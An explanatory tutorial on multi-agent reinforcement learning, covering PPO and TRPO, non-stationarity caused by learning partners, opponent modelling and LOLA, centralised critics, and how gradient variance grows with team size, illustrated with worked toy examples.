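# Non-stationarity and variance in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what they mean for attacks and defences

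## What does reinforcement learning assume when only one agent learns?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Engineers use it to build game-playing programs, control robots and train language models. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in a shared environment, such as a fleet of warehouse robots or two programs playing poker against each other. Most of its methods were first developed for a single agent. Their assumptions are harmless when one agent learns alone, but become important when other agents are also learning or when one agent tries to make another fail.

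Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the central method in this subject, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. According to *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), PPO is now the dominant algorithm both in large-scale reinforcement learning and in tuning language models on human feedback, but its theory is still less complete than that of the methods it grew from.

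### A decision process with one agent

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states, or situations the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions it can take. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function r determines the number the agent receives at each step. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step the agent has to wait for it.

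Suppose a robot delivering a parcel stands at a fork, where it can take a short corridor or a long detour. The detour always works and earns 3. The corridor is clear half the time, and the robot then earns 10 for a quick delivery. Otherwise the corridor is blocked, and the robot earns nothing and returns to the fork to choose again. Delivery ends the episode. This example has two states (at the fork and delivered) and two actions (corridor and detour), and γ is 0.8.

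A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, given as probabilities π(a | s). Suppose this robot starts out by tossing a fair coin. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it goes on to collect: 10 if it finds the corridor clear at once, but only 0.8 × 10 = 8 if it fails once and then gets through. The value V(s) is the average return from state s under the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. At the fork these quantities depend on one another, and solving for them gives

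Q(corridor) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.8 × V = 7

Q(detour) = 3

V = 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5

The advantage of an action is the difference A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here it is +2 for the corridor and −2 for the detour, so the robot should take the corridor more often.

### Learning from sampled play

The robot cannot do this sum, because nobody has told it how often the corridor is clear. It has to learn from what happens to it. In Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, the policy has adjustable parameters θ of its own, and learning moves them along the gradient of expected reward. The main result of Sutton and colleagues was that this gradient has a form which an agent can estimate from experience:

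g = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

For every action in an episode, the update takes the parameter change that would make the action more likely, multiplies it by the action's advantage, and adds up the results. This makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average actions less likely.

The E in front stands for an average over all the episodes the policy could produce. Computing it exactly would require knowing the transition probabilities, so the agent plays a batch of episodes and averages over those. This estimate is noisy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the noise grows with the length of the task, because the effect of one action gets mixed up with those of all the actions before and after it.

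A baseline is a quantity subtracted from the reward signal to reduce this noise. To see how much a baseline can help, suppose the robot's policy has one parameter, the log-odds of taking the corridor. At even odds, ∇ log π is +0.5 for the corridor and −0.5 for the detour. After each choice, the robot scores the outcome as the reward plus 0.8 times the value of the state it lands in, and the baseline is V = 5.

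| Outcome at the fork | Probability | Score | Gradient sample, no baseline | Gradient sample, baseline 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, clear | 0.25 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Corridor, not clear | 0.25 | 4 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Detour | 0.50 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Average | | | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance | | | 7.4 | 1.1 |

Both columns average to the same gradient, but the spread falls by more than a factor of six. The average doesn't change because action probabilities always sum to one, so a constant weight on every action pushes all of them up equally and the pushes cancel. Schulman and colleagues prove that this also holds when the baseline depends on the states so far and on earlier actions, but not on the action being evaluated. Using the value function as the baseline turns the weight into the advantage, which gives almost the lowest variance possible.

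In practice the agent does not know V either. It trains a second model, the critic, to predict it, and the critic's errors can bias the gradient. To address this, Schulman and colleagues propose generalised advantage estimation, which starts from the one-step prediction error δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) and adds later errors with weights that shrink by a factor γλ at each step. With λ = 1 the estimate uses the whole observed return, which is noisy but free of any bias from the critic. With λ = 0 it uses a single step and relies on the critic's prediction for the rest. They consider bias more dangerous than variance, because more samples reduce variance but not bias.

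### PPO step by step

A gradient estimate tells the agent which way to move from where it stands now. Play is expensive to collect, so it is tempting to take many steps on the same batch, but in the PPO paper Schulman and colleagues report that doing this with the plain gradient often produces destructively large changes of policy. PPO allows several passes over a batch and takes away the reward for moving far. It repeats this loop:

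1. Collect play with the current policy, now labelled π_old.
2. Estimate the advantage Â of every action in the batch, with the critic's help.
3. For each of these actions, form the ratio of its new probability to its old one, π(a | s) / π_old(a | s). The ratio starts at 1.
4. Adjust the parameters, over several passes, to raise the average of min( ratio × Â, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â ), where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the ends of the range. A common setting is ε = 0.2.
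5. Make the new policy the current one, discard the batch and start again.

Because the data came from the old policy, the ratio reweights each action by how much more or less often the new policy would choose it. The tutorial *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the ratio can become very large for an action the old policy rarely took, and a few such samples can then push the policy in the wrong direction.

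If the robot's corridor samples now have their true advantage of +2, the objective depends on how the optimiser changes the corridor's probability from its old value of 0.5.

| New probability of corridor | Ratio | Ratio × 2 | Clipped ratio × 2 | Term PPO uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
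| 0.70 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Once the corridor's probability passes 0.6, the term's gradient is zero and the corridor samples no longer contribute to the update. The detour samples, with advantage −2, stop contributing at the same point, where the detour's probability has fallen to 0.4 and its ratio to 0.8. The top row shows why the objective takes the minimum. If an update has moved the policy the wrong way, the unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient stays nonzero and raises the corridor's probability again.

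Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot-control tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without a clip or any other penalty, the average score was −0.39, worse than random, mostly because performance collapsed on one task. With the clip set at ε = 0.2, the average was 0.82.

However, clipping discourages large policy changes without preventing them. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows that ratios do leave the range in practice. A sample outside the range no longer contributes to the update, but the rest of the batch still changes the shared parameters and can move that sample's ratio further out. *BandPO* (2026) notes that a fixed range also limits the change in an action's probability in proportion to its old probability, so a robot that took the corridor 1% of the time would lose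 its incentive to go higher at 1.2%, however good the corridor was.

### Why small steps are safe

The case for limiting the step comes from an earlier method, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) set out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO). Write η(π) for the expected return of a policy. To predict η for a new policy exactly, one would have to know how often the new policy will visit each state. TRPO uses a surrogate L instead, which scores the new policy's actions with the old policy's advantages and keeps the old policy's visit frequencies. Close to the old policy this is a good prediction, and it gets worse with distance. The theorem puts a limit on how much worse:

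η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C α², with C = 4γ A_max / (1 − γ)²

Here A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and α is the largest policy change in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities.

For the robot, α is the increase in the corridor's probability, and C comes to 160. Under the old policy it makes 1.25 discounted visits to the fork per episode and gains 4α at each, so the surrogate gain is 5α, against a penalty of 160α². With a step of 0.01, the gain is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.016, so the policy is guaranteed to improve. With a step of 0.1, which PPO's clip allowed above, the gain is 0.5 and the penalty is 1.6, so there is no such guarantee. The gain shrinks in proportion to the step and the penalty with its square, so whenever the surrogate's gradient is nonzero, the gain exceeds the penalty for a small enough step. For this robot, that is any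 step below about 0.031.

The bound is very conservative. The larger step raises the robot's value from 5 to 5.53, slightly more than the surrogate's prediction of 5.5. Schulman and colleagues say that the penalty in the theorem would make steps very small in practice, so TRPO replaces it with a cap on the average change of policy per update. Each update still has to solve a constrained optimisation problem, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as highly inefficient and hard to apply at large scale. PPO replaces the constraint with clipping, which takes less computation. PPO therefore keeps the theorem's reasoning but not its guarantee. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) drops the link to TRPO and proves convergence by treating PPO as a policy gradient method that reuses its samples.

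### What has to stay fixed

All of this relies on two assumptions. The first is that transitions and rewards stay the same from one update to the next, which Chen and colleagues build into their definition of the MDP. The robot's own learning changes which states it visits, and the penalty term accounts for that. But the ratio corrects only for changes in the robot's own policy. If the corridor were clear half the time while the robot collected its batch and hardly ever afterwards, the estimate of +2 would be out of date, and no clip on the robot's probabilities would correct it. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the theorem, whose proof needs a stationary MDP. Other agents' updates break that condition, an effect known as non-stationarity.

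The other assumption is that there is one objective to improve. The bound compares two values of a single quantity, η, and an MDP always has at least one policy that is best from every state, so "better" has a clear meaning throughout training.

### Adding the other agents

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the MDP is the wrong model when there are other adaptive agents, because it can treat them only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He proposed using an extension of the MDP, the Markov game, instead. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, write it as (N, S, A, P, R, γ), which corresponds to the MDP part by part. Suppose the obstacle in the robot's way were a second robot with its own parcel.

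| Part | MDP | Markov game | With two robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | one, left implicit | a set of n agents | robots 1 and 2 |
| States | S | S, shared by all | who has delivered |
| Actions | A | joint actions, A¹ × … × Aⁿ | four pairs of routes while both are at the fork |
| Transitions | P(s′ \| s, a) | P(s′ \| s, a¹, …, aⁿ) | the corridor is clear only if the other robot stays out |
| Rewards | r | one function per agent, r¹, …, rⁿ | each robot earns for its own parcel |
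| Discount | γ | γ | 0.8 |

The game reduces to an MDP when n = 1. When there is a second robot (n = 2), the one-half chance of a clear corridor comes from that robot's policy rather than from the building.

Separate reward functions also make it harder to define a good policy. Littman observes that in many Markov games no policy is best against every opponent. Game theory addresses this with notions of equilibrium. In a small football game on a grid, Littman trained one player against a random opponent with Q-learning, a single-agent method that learns action values. The player won 99.4% of its games against that opponent. He then froze its policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the player won none of its games against the challenger.

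PPO's formula can still be applied in such a game. Duque and colleagues write the same clipped objective for each player i, with player i's own probability ratio and an advantage that depends on the joint action. The clip restrains only player i's policy.

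## Why does the environment keep changing when several agents learn?

In the two-robot delivery game, both robots return to the fork if both enter the corridor; otherwise, both deliver. These rules never change, but each robot experiences only an average over the other's choices, and that average shifts whenever the other robot learns.

### The rules one agent faces

Write a⁻ⁱ for the actions of all agents except agent i, and π⁻ⁱ for their joint policy. The chance that agent i's action leads from state s to state s′ is the game's transition probability, averaged over what the others might do:

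Pᵢ(s′ | s, aⁱ) = Σ π⁻ⁱ(a⁻ⁱ | s) P(s′ | s, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ)

The sum runs over all the others' joint actions. The reward agent i can expect is an average of the same kind:

Rᵢ(s, aⁱ) = Σ π⁻ⁱ(a⁻ⁱ | s) rⁱ(s, aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ)

The transition function P and agent i's reward function rⁱ are part of the game and stay fixed. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identify the other agents' policies, π⁻ⁱ, as the part that changes during training, and π⁻ⁱ changes every time one of those agents updates its policy.

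The probability that robot 1 finds the corridor clear is the probability that robot 2 takes the detour. While robot 2 tosses a fair coin, this is 0.5, and robot 1 faces the same decision process as when it was alone, with an advantage of +2 for the corridor. Now suppose robot 2 learns that the corridor gives a higher return and starts taking it 95% of the time. If robot 1 still chooses by tossing a fair coin, its value for the corridor falls from 7 to 2.65, below the 3 it gets for the detour. Its value at the fork falls from 5 to 2.82, and the corridor's advantage falls to −0.18. Robot 1 should now favour the detour, even though neither the building nor its own policy has changed.

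A smaller example shows the same effect in the reward. Two agents each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If the partner chooses A 90% of the time, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.1. If the partner then switches to choosing A 10% of the time, the two values swap. An agent that averages over remembered rounds, half from before the change and half from after, values A at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and B also at 0.5. Although the remembered rounds all happened, these averages are correct only for a partner who chooses A half the time, which the agent never had.

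### What counts as non-stationarity

If a partner chooses A with a fixed probability of 0.9, an agent can't be sure what the partner will do in any single round, but it can learn the probability from enough rounds. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues note in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) that single-agent methods suffice when the other agents follow fixed random policies. More data improves the agent's estimate while the partner's policy stays fixed, but after the policy changes, more data can make the estimate worse if most of it comes from before the change.

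A partner can react to the agent without being non-stationary. Suppose the partner in the matching game always copies the agent's previous action. If the agent keeps no record of that action, the payoff of A will seem to rise and fall for no reason, but once the agent adds the action to its state, repeating it always earns 1. The problem here is partial observability, meaning that the agent lacks information it needs to predict what happens next. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) lists partial observability as a separate problem from non-stationarity, and learning partners cause drift even when every agent sees the full state. The two problems make each other worse. An agent usually sees at most a sample of the others' actions, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) notes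 that such samples can hardly reveal the policies behind them.

An environment can also change for reasons unrelated to what the robots have learned, for instance if the building's owner closes the corridor for repairs. Changes that come from other learners, however, may be a response to the agent's own behaviour. The more often robot 1 takes the corridor, the less reward robot 2 gets from it, and the more reason robot 2 has to switch to the detour. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call this endogenous non-stationarity, which they define as change in transitions or rewards that arises because others adapt to a policy after its deployment. They argue that a policy which aggressively exploits past regularities gives others a stronger incentive to adapt, and so ends those regularities sooner. This is a conceptual argument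 from a position paper, but repeated rock-paper-scissors shows the mechanism. In the version that Papoudakis and colleagues describe, one agent develops a preference for paper, the other learns to play scissors, and the first then has to change again. The section on competition discusses whether play like this ever settles.

### What stops working

Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action's value and moves it a little towards the latest reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In a fixed MDP with finitely many states and actions, these estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes meet certain conditions. When other agents learn at the same time, the MDP is no longer fixed, so the convergence proof no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues report that agents that ignore this may fail to converge, except in some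 special settings.

Value estimates also lag behind the true values. Suppose the agent in the matching game moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. After the partner's switch, it takes about seven tries of each action before the average estimate for B overtakes the one for A. With steps of one hundredth, it takes about 69. While the partner is steady, the smaller steps give a typical error of about 0.02, compared with 0.07 for the larger steps, because they average out chance. An agent therefore has to trade accuracy against speed. In a fixed environment, it could avoid this by shrinking its steps over time. The lag is worse for actions the agent seldom tries, so if it has learned to prefer A, it may take a long time to discover that B has become better.

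A changing environment causes the most trouble when agents learn from stored experience. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate action values, usually stores past steps in a large memory and trains on random samples from it. This method, called experience replay, makes training more stable and uses each step several times. But if the other agents have changed since a step was stored, the agent learns from an environment that no longer exists, as in the matching game's estimate of 0.5. PPO discards its batch after each update, so it has no such memory of old steps. Its critic can still be out of date because its parameters retain what it learned from earlier behaviour.

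### How well does ignoring the problem work?

The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent method and treats the others as part of the environment. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Foerster and colleagues cite substantial evidence that independent Q-learning often works well in practice, but note that those results did not involve deep learning. Zhang and colleagues also say that independent learning can perform satisfactorily despite the lack of guarantees. However, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) say in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that independent Q-learning does not perform well in practice, and independent policy-gradient learners also did poorly in their experiments.

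One likely reason for the disagreement is how fast the other agents change. Foerster and colleagues expect independent learning to work as long as each agent can gradually track the others' policies. If the partner's chance of choosing A in the matching game fell by one percentage point per round instead of all at once, an agent could track it closely. With a step size of 0.1 and A tried in every round, its estimate would trail the true value by at most about 0.1. Learning can therefore work even without a convergence proof.

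### Five ways to respond

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort methods by how they deal with other agents' changes, and illustrate them with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose to cooperate or defect in each round. With the payoffs in *LOQA* (2024), each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Each player does better in a single round by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

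| Category | What the agent does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Assumes a fixed opponent | Q-learning | The learned policy may be wrong once the opponent switches strategy |
| Forget | Keeps replacing old information with recent observations | WoLF-PHC, which learns at different speeds when winning and losing | Its convergence guarantee is lost if the opponent uses another method |
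| Respond to target opponents | Prepares for a particular kind of opponent | Minimax-Q, Littman's method, which assumes the opponent minimises the agent's reward | Performs poorly against opponents of another kind |
| Learn opponent models | Infers the opponent's strategy from play and responds to it | RL-CD, which detects changes and learns new models | Assumes infrequent changes and an opponent that does not reason about the agent |
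| Theory of mind | Assumes that the opponent is modelling the agent too | Recursive modelling | Needs basic strategies in advance and can require a lot of computation |

The rows are ordered from the simplest assumptions to the most complex, but a method further down is not necessarily better. An agent that models its opponent's reasoning gains little if the opponent doesn't reason.

### Correcting the memory

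Early work on deep multi-agent learning switched experience replay off or kept only recent steps. Foerster and colleagues object that both choices waste data and can make training unstable. One of their two alternatives stores, with each step, the probability that the other agents gave to the actions they took. When the agent later trains on that step, it multiplies the loss by the ratio of the other agents' current probability of taking those actions to the stored probability.

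In the matching game, an old round in which the partner chose A gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and an old round in which it chose B gets 0.9/0.1 = 9. The weighted average value of A over the old rounds is 0.9 × 1/9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 × 0 = 0.1, which is correct for the new partner. But the rounds with a weight of 9 make up only a tenth of the old data and carry 90% of the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on a few samples. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can have very large variance, and that limiting the weights brings back bias. The correction also requires knowing the other agents' policies, and it is only approximate when agents can't see the full state.

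Their other method keeps the old data and adds a label, or fingerprint, that identifies the stage of training each step came from. In the matching game, a label of "before" or "after" would be enough to learn a value for A of 0.9 before and 0.1 after. In principle, an agent could take the other agents' whole policies as input, which would make its problem stationary, but a neural network policy has far too many parameters for this. The fingerprint only has to distinguish the policies that occur in the replay memory. Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on small-group combat in the video game StarCraft, where each unit sees only part of the field, and report that both made it possible to combine replay with independent learners.

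*A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a further variant in which all agents train on steps from the same period of play.

### Modelling the other agent

An agent can also estimate the others' current policies directly. In the matching game, this is much faster than learning values by trial and error, because each time the agent sees its partner's move, it learns something about the value of both A and B, even though it chose only one of them.

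Lowe and colleagues train models of other agents' policies to give high probability to the actions those agents are observed to take. Papoudakis and colleagues describe one method in which the agent uses a separate network to represent the opponent's behaviour, and another in which it reuses its own policy network to infer the opponent's goal.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why modelling other agents remains difficult. Their policies keep changing while the agent collects data about them, so a model can become outdated just as a value estimate does. And if the other agents are also building models, then agent 1 has to predict what agent 2 expects agent 1 to do, and so on without an obvious end.

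### Anticipating the other agent's update

If the other agent is learning, its next change may be predictable. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduces LOLA, a method that uses this. An ordinary, or "naive", learner improves its return V¹(θ¹, θ²) and treats the opponent's parameters θ² as fixed. A LOLA learner improves V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is one naive learning step by the opponent, with step size η.

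Earlier work had predicted this step in order to respond to it. LOLA also takes into account that agent 1 can influence the step, by adding this term to the naive gradient:

η × (∂V¹/∂θ²) × (∂²V²/∂θ¹∂θ²)

The first derivative measures how much agent 1's return depends on the opponent's parameters. The second measures how a change in agent 1's parameters would alter the direction in which the opponent learns.

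In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this extra term is zero. The opponent's return is V² = −2 + 2p¹ − p², where p¹ and p² are the probabilities that agent 1 and the opponent cooperate. Agent 1's cooperation helps the opponent, but the opponent loses the same amount by cooperating whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 therefore cannot influence what the opponent learns, and both learn to defect.

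In the repeated game, agent 1 can make its behaviour depend on the opponent's last move. Let it cooperate with probability c after the opponent cooperated and with probability d after it defected, and let the opponent cooperate with a constant probability q. Over many rounds the opponent's average payoff is −2 + 2(qc + (1 − q)d) − q. The slope of this in q is 2(c − d) − 1, so a naive opponent will learn to cooperate once c exceeds d by more than a half. With c = d = q = 0.5 and η = 0.25, agent 1's gradients are:

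| | Cooperate after cooperation (c) | Cooperate after defection (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive gradient | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| LOLA's extra term | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | +0.5 | −1.5 |

A naive learner lowers both probabilities and moves towards always defecting. The LOLA learner raises c and lowers d, which moves it towards tit-for-tat and eventually makes cooperation worthwhile for the opponent.

Foerster and colleagues found the same pattern when both agents learned. At the end of 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners mostly defected and averaged about −2 per round, while pairs of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat. Gradients estimated from sampled play gave similar but noisier results. In a tournament against other learning methods, LOLA had the highest average return in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

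However, LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to the same expectation. LOLA can push agents away from a stable point where they should have stayed, because its extra gradient term may not be zero there. The stable version mixes LOLA with a more cautious method that anticipates the opponent's step without trying to steer it, which restores a convergence guarantee. *COLA* instead tries to make each agent's predictions consistent with an opponent that is also looking ahead. LOLA also needs the opponent's parameters or a model of its policy, as well as an estimate of how the opponent's return depends on both policies.

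### Letting the critic see every action

Lowe and colleagues instead give each agent a centralised critic, which receives the actions of all agents and information about the state, such as every agent's observations. Each agent's policy receives only that agent's observations. Since the critic is needed only in training, the agents can still act separately afterwards.

This helps because the next state depends on the others' policies only through the actions they take. Once all the actions are given, the policies make no further difference:

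P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aⁿ, π¹, …, πⁿ) = P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aⁿ)

The same is true of the immediate reward. In the matching game, the critic learns a value of 1 for (A, A) and (B, B), and 0 for (A, B) and (B, A). These values are correct before and after the partner's switch, and the mixed memory that gave 0.5 for both actions now gives the correct value for each pair.

The agent still has to choose between A and B without knowing what its partner will do, so it must average the critic's values over the partner's likely actions. If it takes those actions from old entries in the replay memory, it again gets 0.5 for both. This can happen in Lowe and colleagues' method, because the policy update replaces the agent's own stored action with its current choice but keeps the other agents' stored actions.

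In games that last more than one step, the critic's values can also change. It learns from a target of this form:

target = rⁱ + γ Qᵢ(next state, everyone's next actions)

The next actions come from the current policies, so the target changes when those policies do. In the two-robot game, if robot 1 takes the corridor and robot 2 takes the detour, the critic's value for robot 1 is always 10. If both take the corridor, they earn nothing and return to the fork, so the critic's value is 0.8 times the value of being at the fork. That product is 4 while robot 2 tosses a coin, but 2.26 once it takes the corridor 95% of the time. Papoudakis and colleagues say that each agent perceives the environment as stationary under this method, which is true of the transitions but not of the value of future play. Lowe and colleagues note that the update requires the other agents' policies, and they suggest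 estimating these when they aren't available.

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so a critic that takes them as input has more to learn. It can also add noise to the policy gradient, as the next section explains. Training it requires collecting every agent's actions, which Zhang and colleagues observe is easy in a simulator but impossible in many real applications.

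### Adapting to a changed policy

Since the value of future play depends on the other agents' policies, an agent would ideally take those policies as an input. Lin and colleagues try this by writing policies as source code instead of neural networks. A language model reads the opponent's code and writes a program that responds to it. It then revises the program using the results of play and automatic tests that the code runs. They report that this method solves several standard coordination games and a small grid world in which agents have to cooperate to collect food.

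Agents that read each other's code can reach agreements that they would not reach by learning from payoffs alone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where LOLA has nothing to influence, two programs can sustain cooperation if each first checks that the other is equivalent to itself. But this only works if the agents reveal their code and the language model interprets it correctly. Each revision also treats the opponent's code as fixed, so if two agents in the matching game started on different actions and revised at the same time, they would swap actions and still fail to match.

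Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, consider a partner whose behaviour changes by a known amount. They describe that behaviour by a number κ and average over the partner's actions to get the transitions the learner faces, as in the formula at the start of this section. They then calculate how the learner's best parameters θ* would move with κ:

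θ*(new κ) ≈ θ*(old κ) − H⁻¹M × (change in κ)

M measures how the learner's policy gradient changes with κ, and H measures the curvature of the learner's return, which determines how far the parameters must move to bring the gradient back to zero. The learner can therefore adjust its policy before playing a round against the changed partner.

This was tested in a pursuit game on a 20 × 20 grid. A learner trained with PPO controlled two attackers, one of whom secretly held a key and had to reach a target row. The defender mixed two fixed policies, and κ set how much it relied on its beliefs about who held the key. In six tests with different changes in κ, the adjusted policy's average return before any new training was 0.21 to 0.66 higher than the old policy's. The advantage lasted through further training in several of the tests and gradually narrowed in the others.

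The method needs a model of the transitions and of how they depend on κ, and its prediction holds only for small enough changes. It would not help in the matching game, where the best response is always A while the partner chooses A more than half the time, but jumps to always B once that probability falls below half. The defender in the experiment was also not learning; it changed once and then stayed the same, so the learner faced a new fixed problem. A defender that was still training would have gone on to respond to the adjusted policy.

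## Why do training signals get noisier as agents are added?

Suppose robot 2 stops learning and tosses a fair coin at the fork every time. This removes the non-stationarity, but robot 1's gradient estimates are still noisy. With a baseline of 5, robot 1's gradient samples had a variance of 1.1. All of that variance comes from whether the corridor is clear, which in the two-robot game depends on robot 2's coin. If robot 2 always took the same route and the baseline were set to match, the variance would be zero.

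Non-stationarity can also occur without variance. If both robots could compute their gradients exactly, the gradients would have no variance, but each robot's update would still change the problem the other one faces.

Variance and non-stationarity therefore need different remedies. Playing more episodes before each update reduces the variance but doesn't stop the other agents from changing afterwards. Smaller updates slow that change but leave each gradient estimate just as noisy.

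*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) connects the noise to credit assignment. When the result improves, an agent can't tell whether its own action or another agent's was responsible.

### When the signal shrinks faster than the noise

Lowe and colleagues use a one-step game to show how noisy training signals can get as agents are added. Each of N agents chooses 0 or 1, initially with equal probability. In the version they analyse, the team receives a reward of 1 if every agent chooses 1, and 0 otherwise.

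Each agent's parameter is its probability of choosing 1, here 0.5. The expected reward is the product of these probabilities, so the true gradient for any one agent is 0.5^(N−1). To estimate it from one round, the agent multiplies the reward by ∇ log π, which is 2 when it chose 1. The estimate is therefore 2 if every agent chose 1, which happens with probability 0.5^N, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 4(0.5^N − 0.5^(2N)), which is 2^N − 1 times the squared gradient.

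| Agents | True gradient | Chance of a non-zero sample | Variance | Variance ÷ squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.12 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.00098 | 0.0039 | 1,023 |

The variance falls as the team grows, but the squared gradient falls much faster. The last column gives the relative variance, which is the number of rounds the agents must average before the typical error is as small as the gradient.

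Lowe and colleagues describe the result as an exponential fall in the chance of a step in the right direction as agents are added. In this game, that chance falls because most samples are zero and leave the policies unchanged; every non-zero sample points the right way. With ten agents, it takes an average of 1,024 rounds to get one useful sample.

The reward in their formal statement is also different from the one in their proof. The statement rewards the team whenever all agents choose the same action, including when they all choose 0. With that reward, the true gradient at 0.5 is exactly zero, because raising the probability of 1 helps one way of agreeing as much as it hurts the other. There is then no right direction until chance has moved the agents off 0.5. (The proof also loses a factor of two in the gradient, but this doesn't affect the ratio of 2^N − 1.)

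A single agent that had to set ten independent switches correctly would face the same numbers, so the example is not purely about having several agents. The noise comes from a rare reward that depends on many random choices, and it shrinks as those choices become less random. If each of the ten agents chose 1 with probability 0.9, the relative variance would be only 1.9.

### When the noise grows with the team

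The pattern reverses if the team instead earns 1 for each agent that chooses 1. Each agent's true gradient is then 1, however large the team is, but its estimate also includes the other agents' contributions, which don't depend on its own choice. If it uses the average reward, N/2, as a baseline, the variance of its estimate is N − 1, which is 9 for a team of ten and 99 for a team of 100.

Kuba and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They begin with an advantage decomposition, which splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent:

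A(s, a¹, …, aⁿ) = A¹(s, a¹) + A²(s, a¹, a²) + … + Aⁿ(s, a¹, …, aⁿ)

Each term measures how much one agent's action changes the expected return, given the actions of agents earlier in the list and averaging over the actions of later ones. In the all-or-nothing game with two agents, the expected reward starts at 0.25. It rises to 0.5 if agent 1 chooses 1, and then to 1 if agent 2 also chooses 1. The joint advantage of 0.75 therefore splits into 0.25 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2. Listing the agents in the other order swaps these shares, so the terms always add up to the joint advantage but don't determine how much credit each agent deserves.

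The variance splits in the same way. Agent 1's term has a variance of 0.0625. Agent 2's term has a variance of 0.25 if agent 1 chose 1 and zero if it didn't, which averages to 0.125. The two terms' variances add up to 0.1875, the variance of the team's reward. Every agent that still acts at random can therefore add to the total.

Kuba and colleagues use this to compare two gradient estimates for agent i. One weights its actions with the values of a centralised critic, which sees every agent's action. The other uses a critic that sees only agent i's own action and averages over what the others might do. The difference between their variances has an upper limit:

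Var(centralised) − Var(own action only) ≤ (n − 1) × (Bε)² / (1 − γ²)

B is the largest size of ∇ log π for agent i, and ε is the largest advantage any single agent's action can have given the other agents' actions. The limit grows linearly with the number of other agents and with the square of how much each can affect the result.

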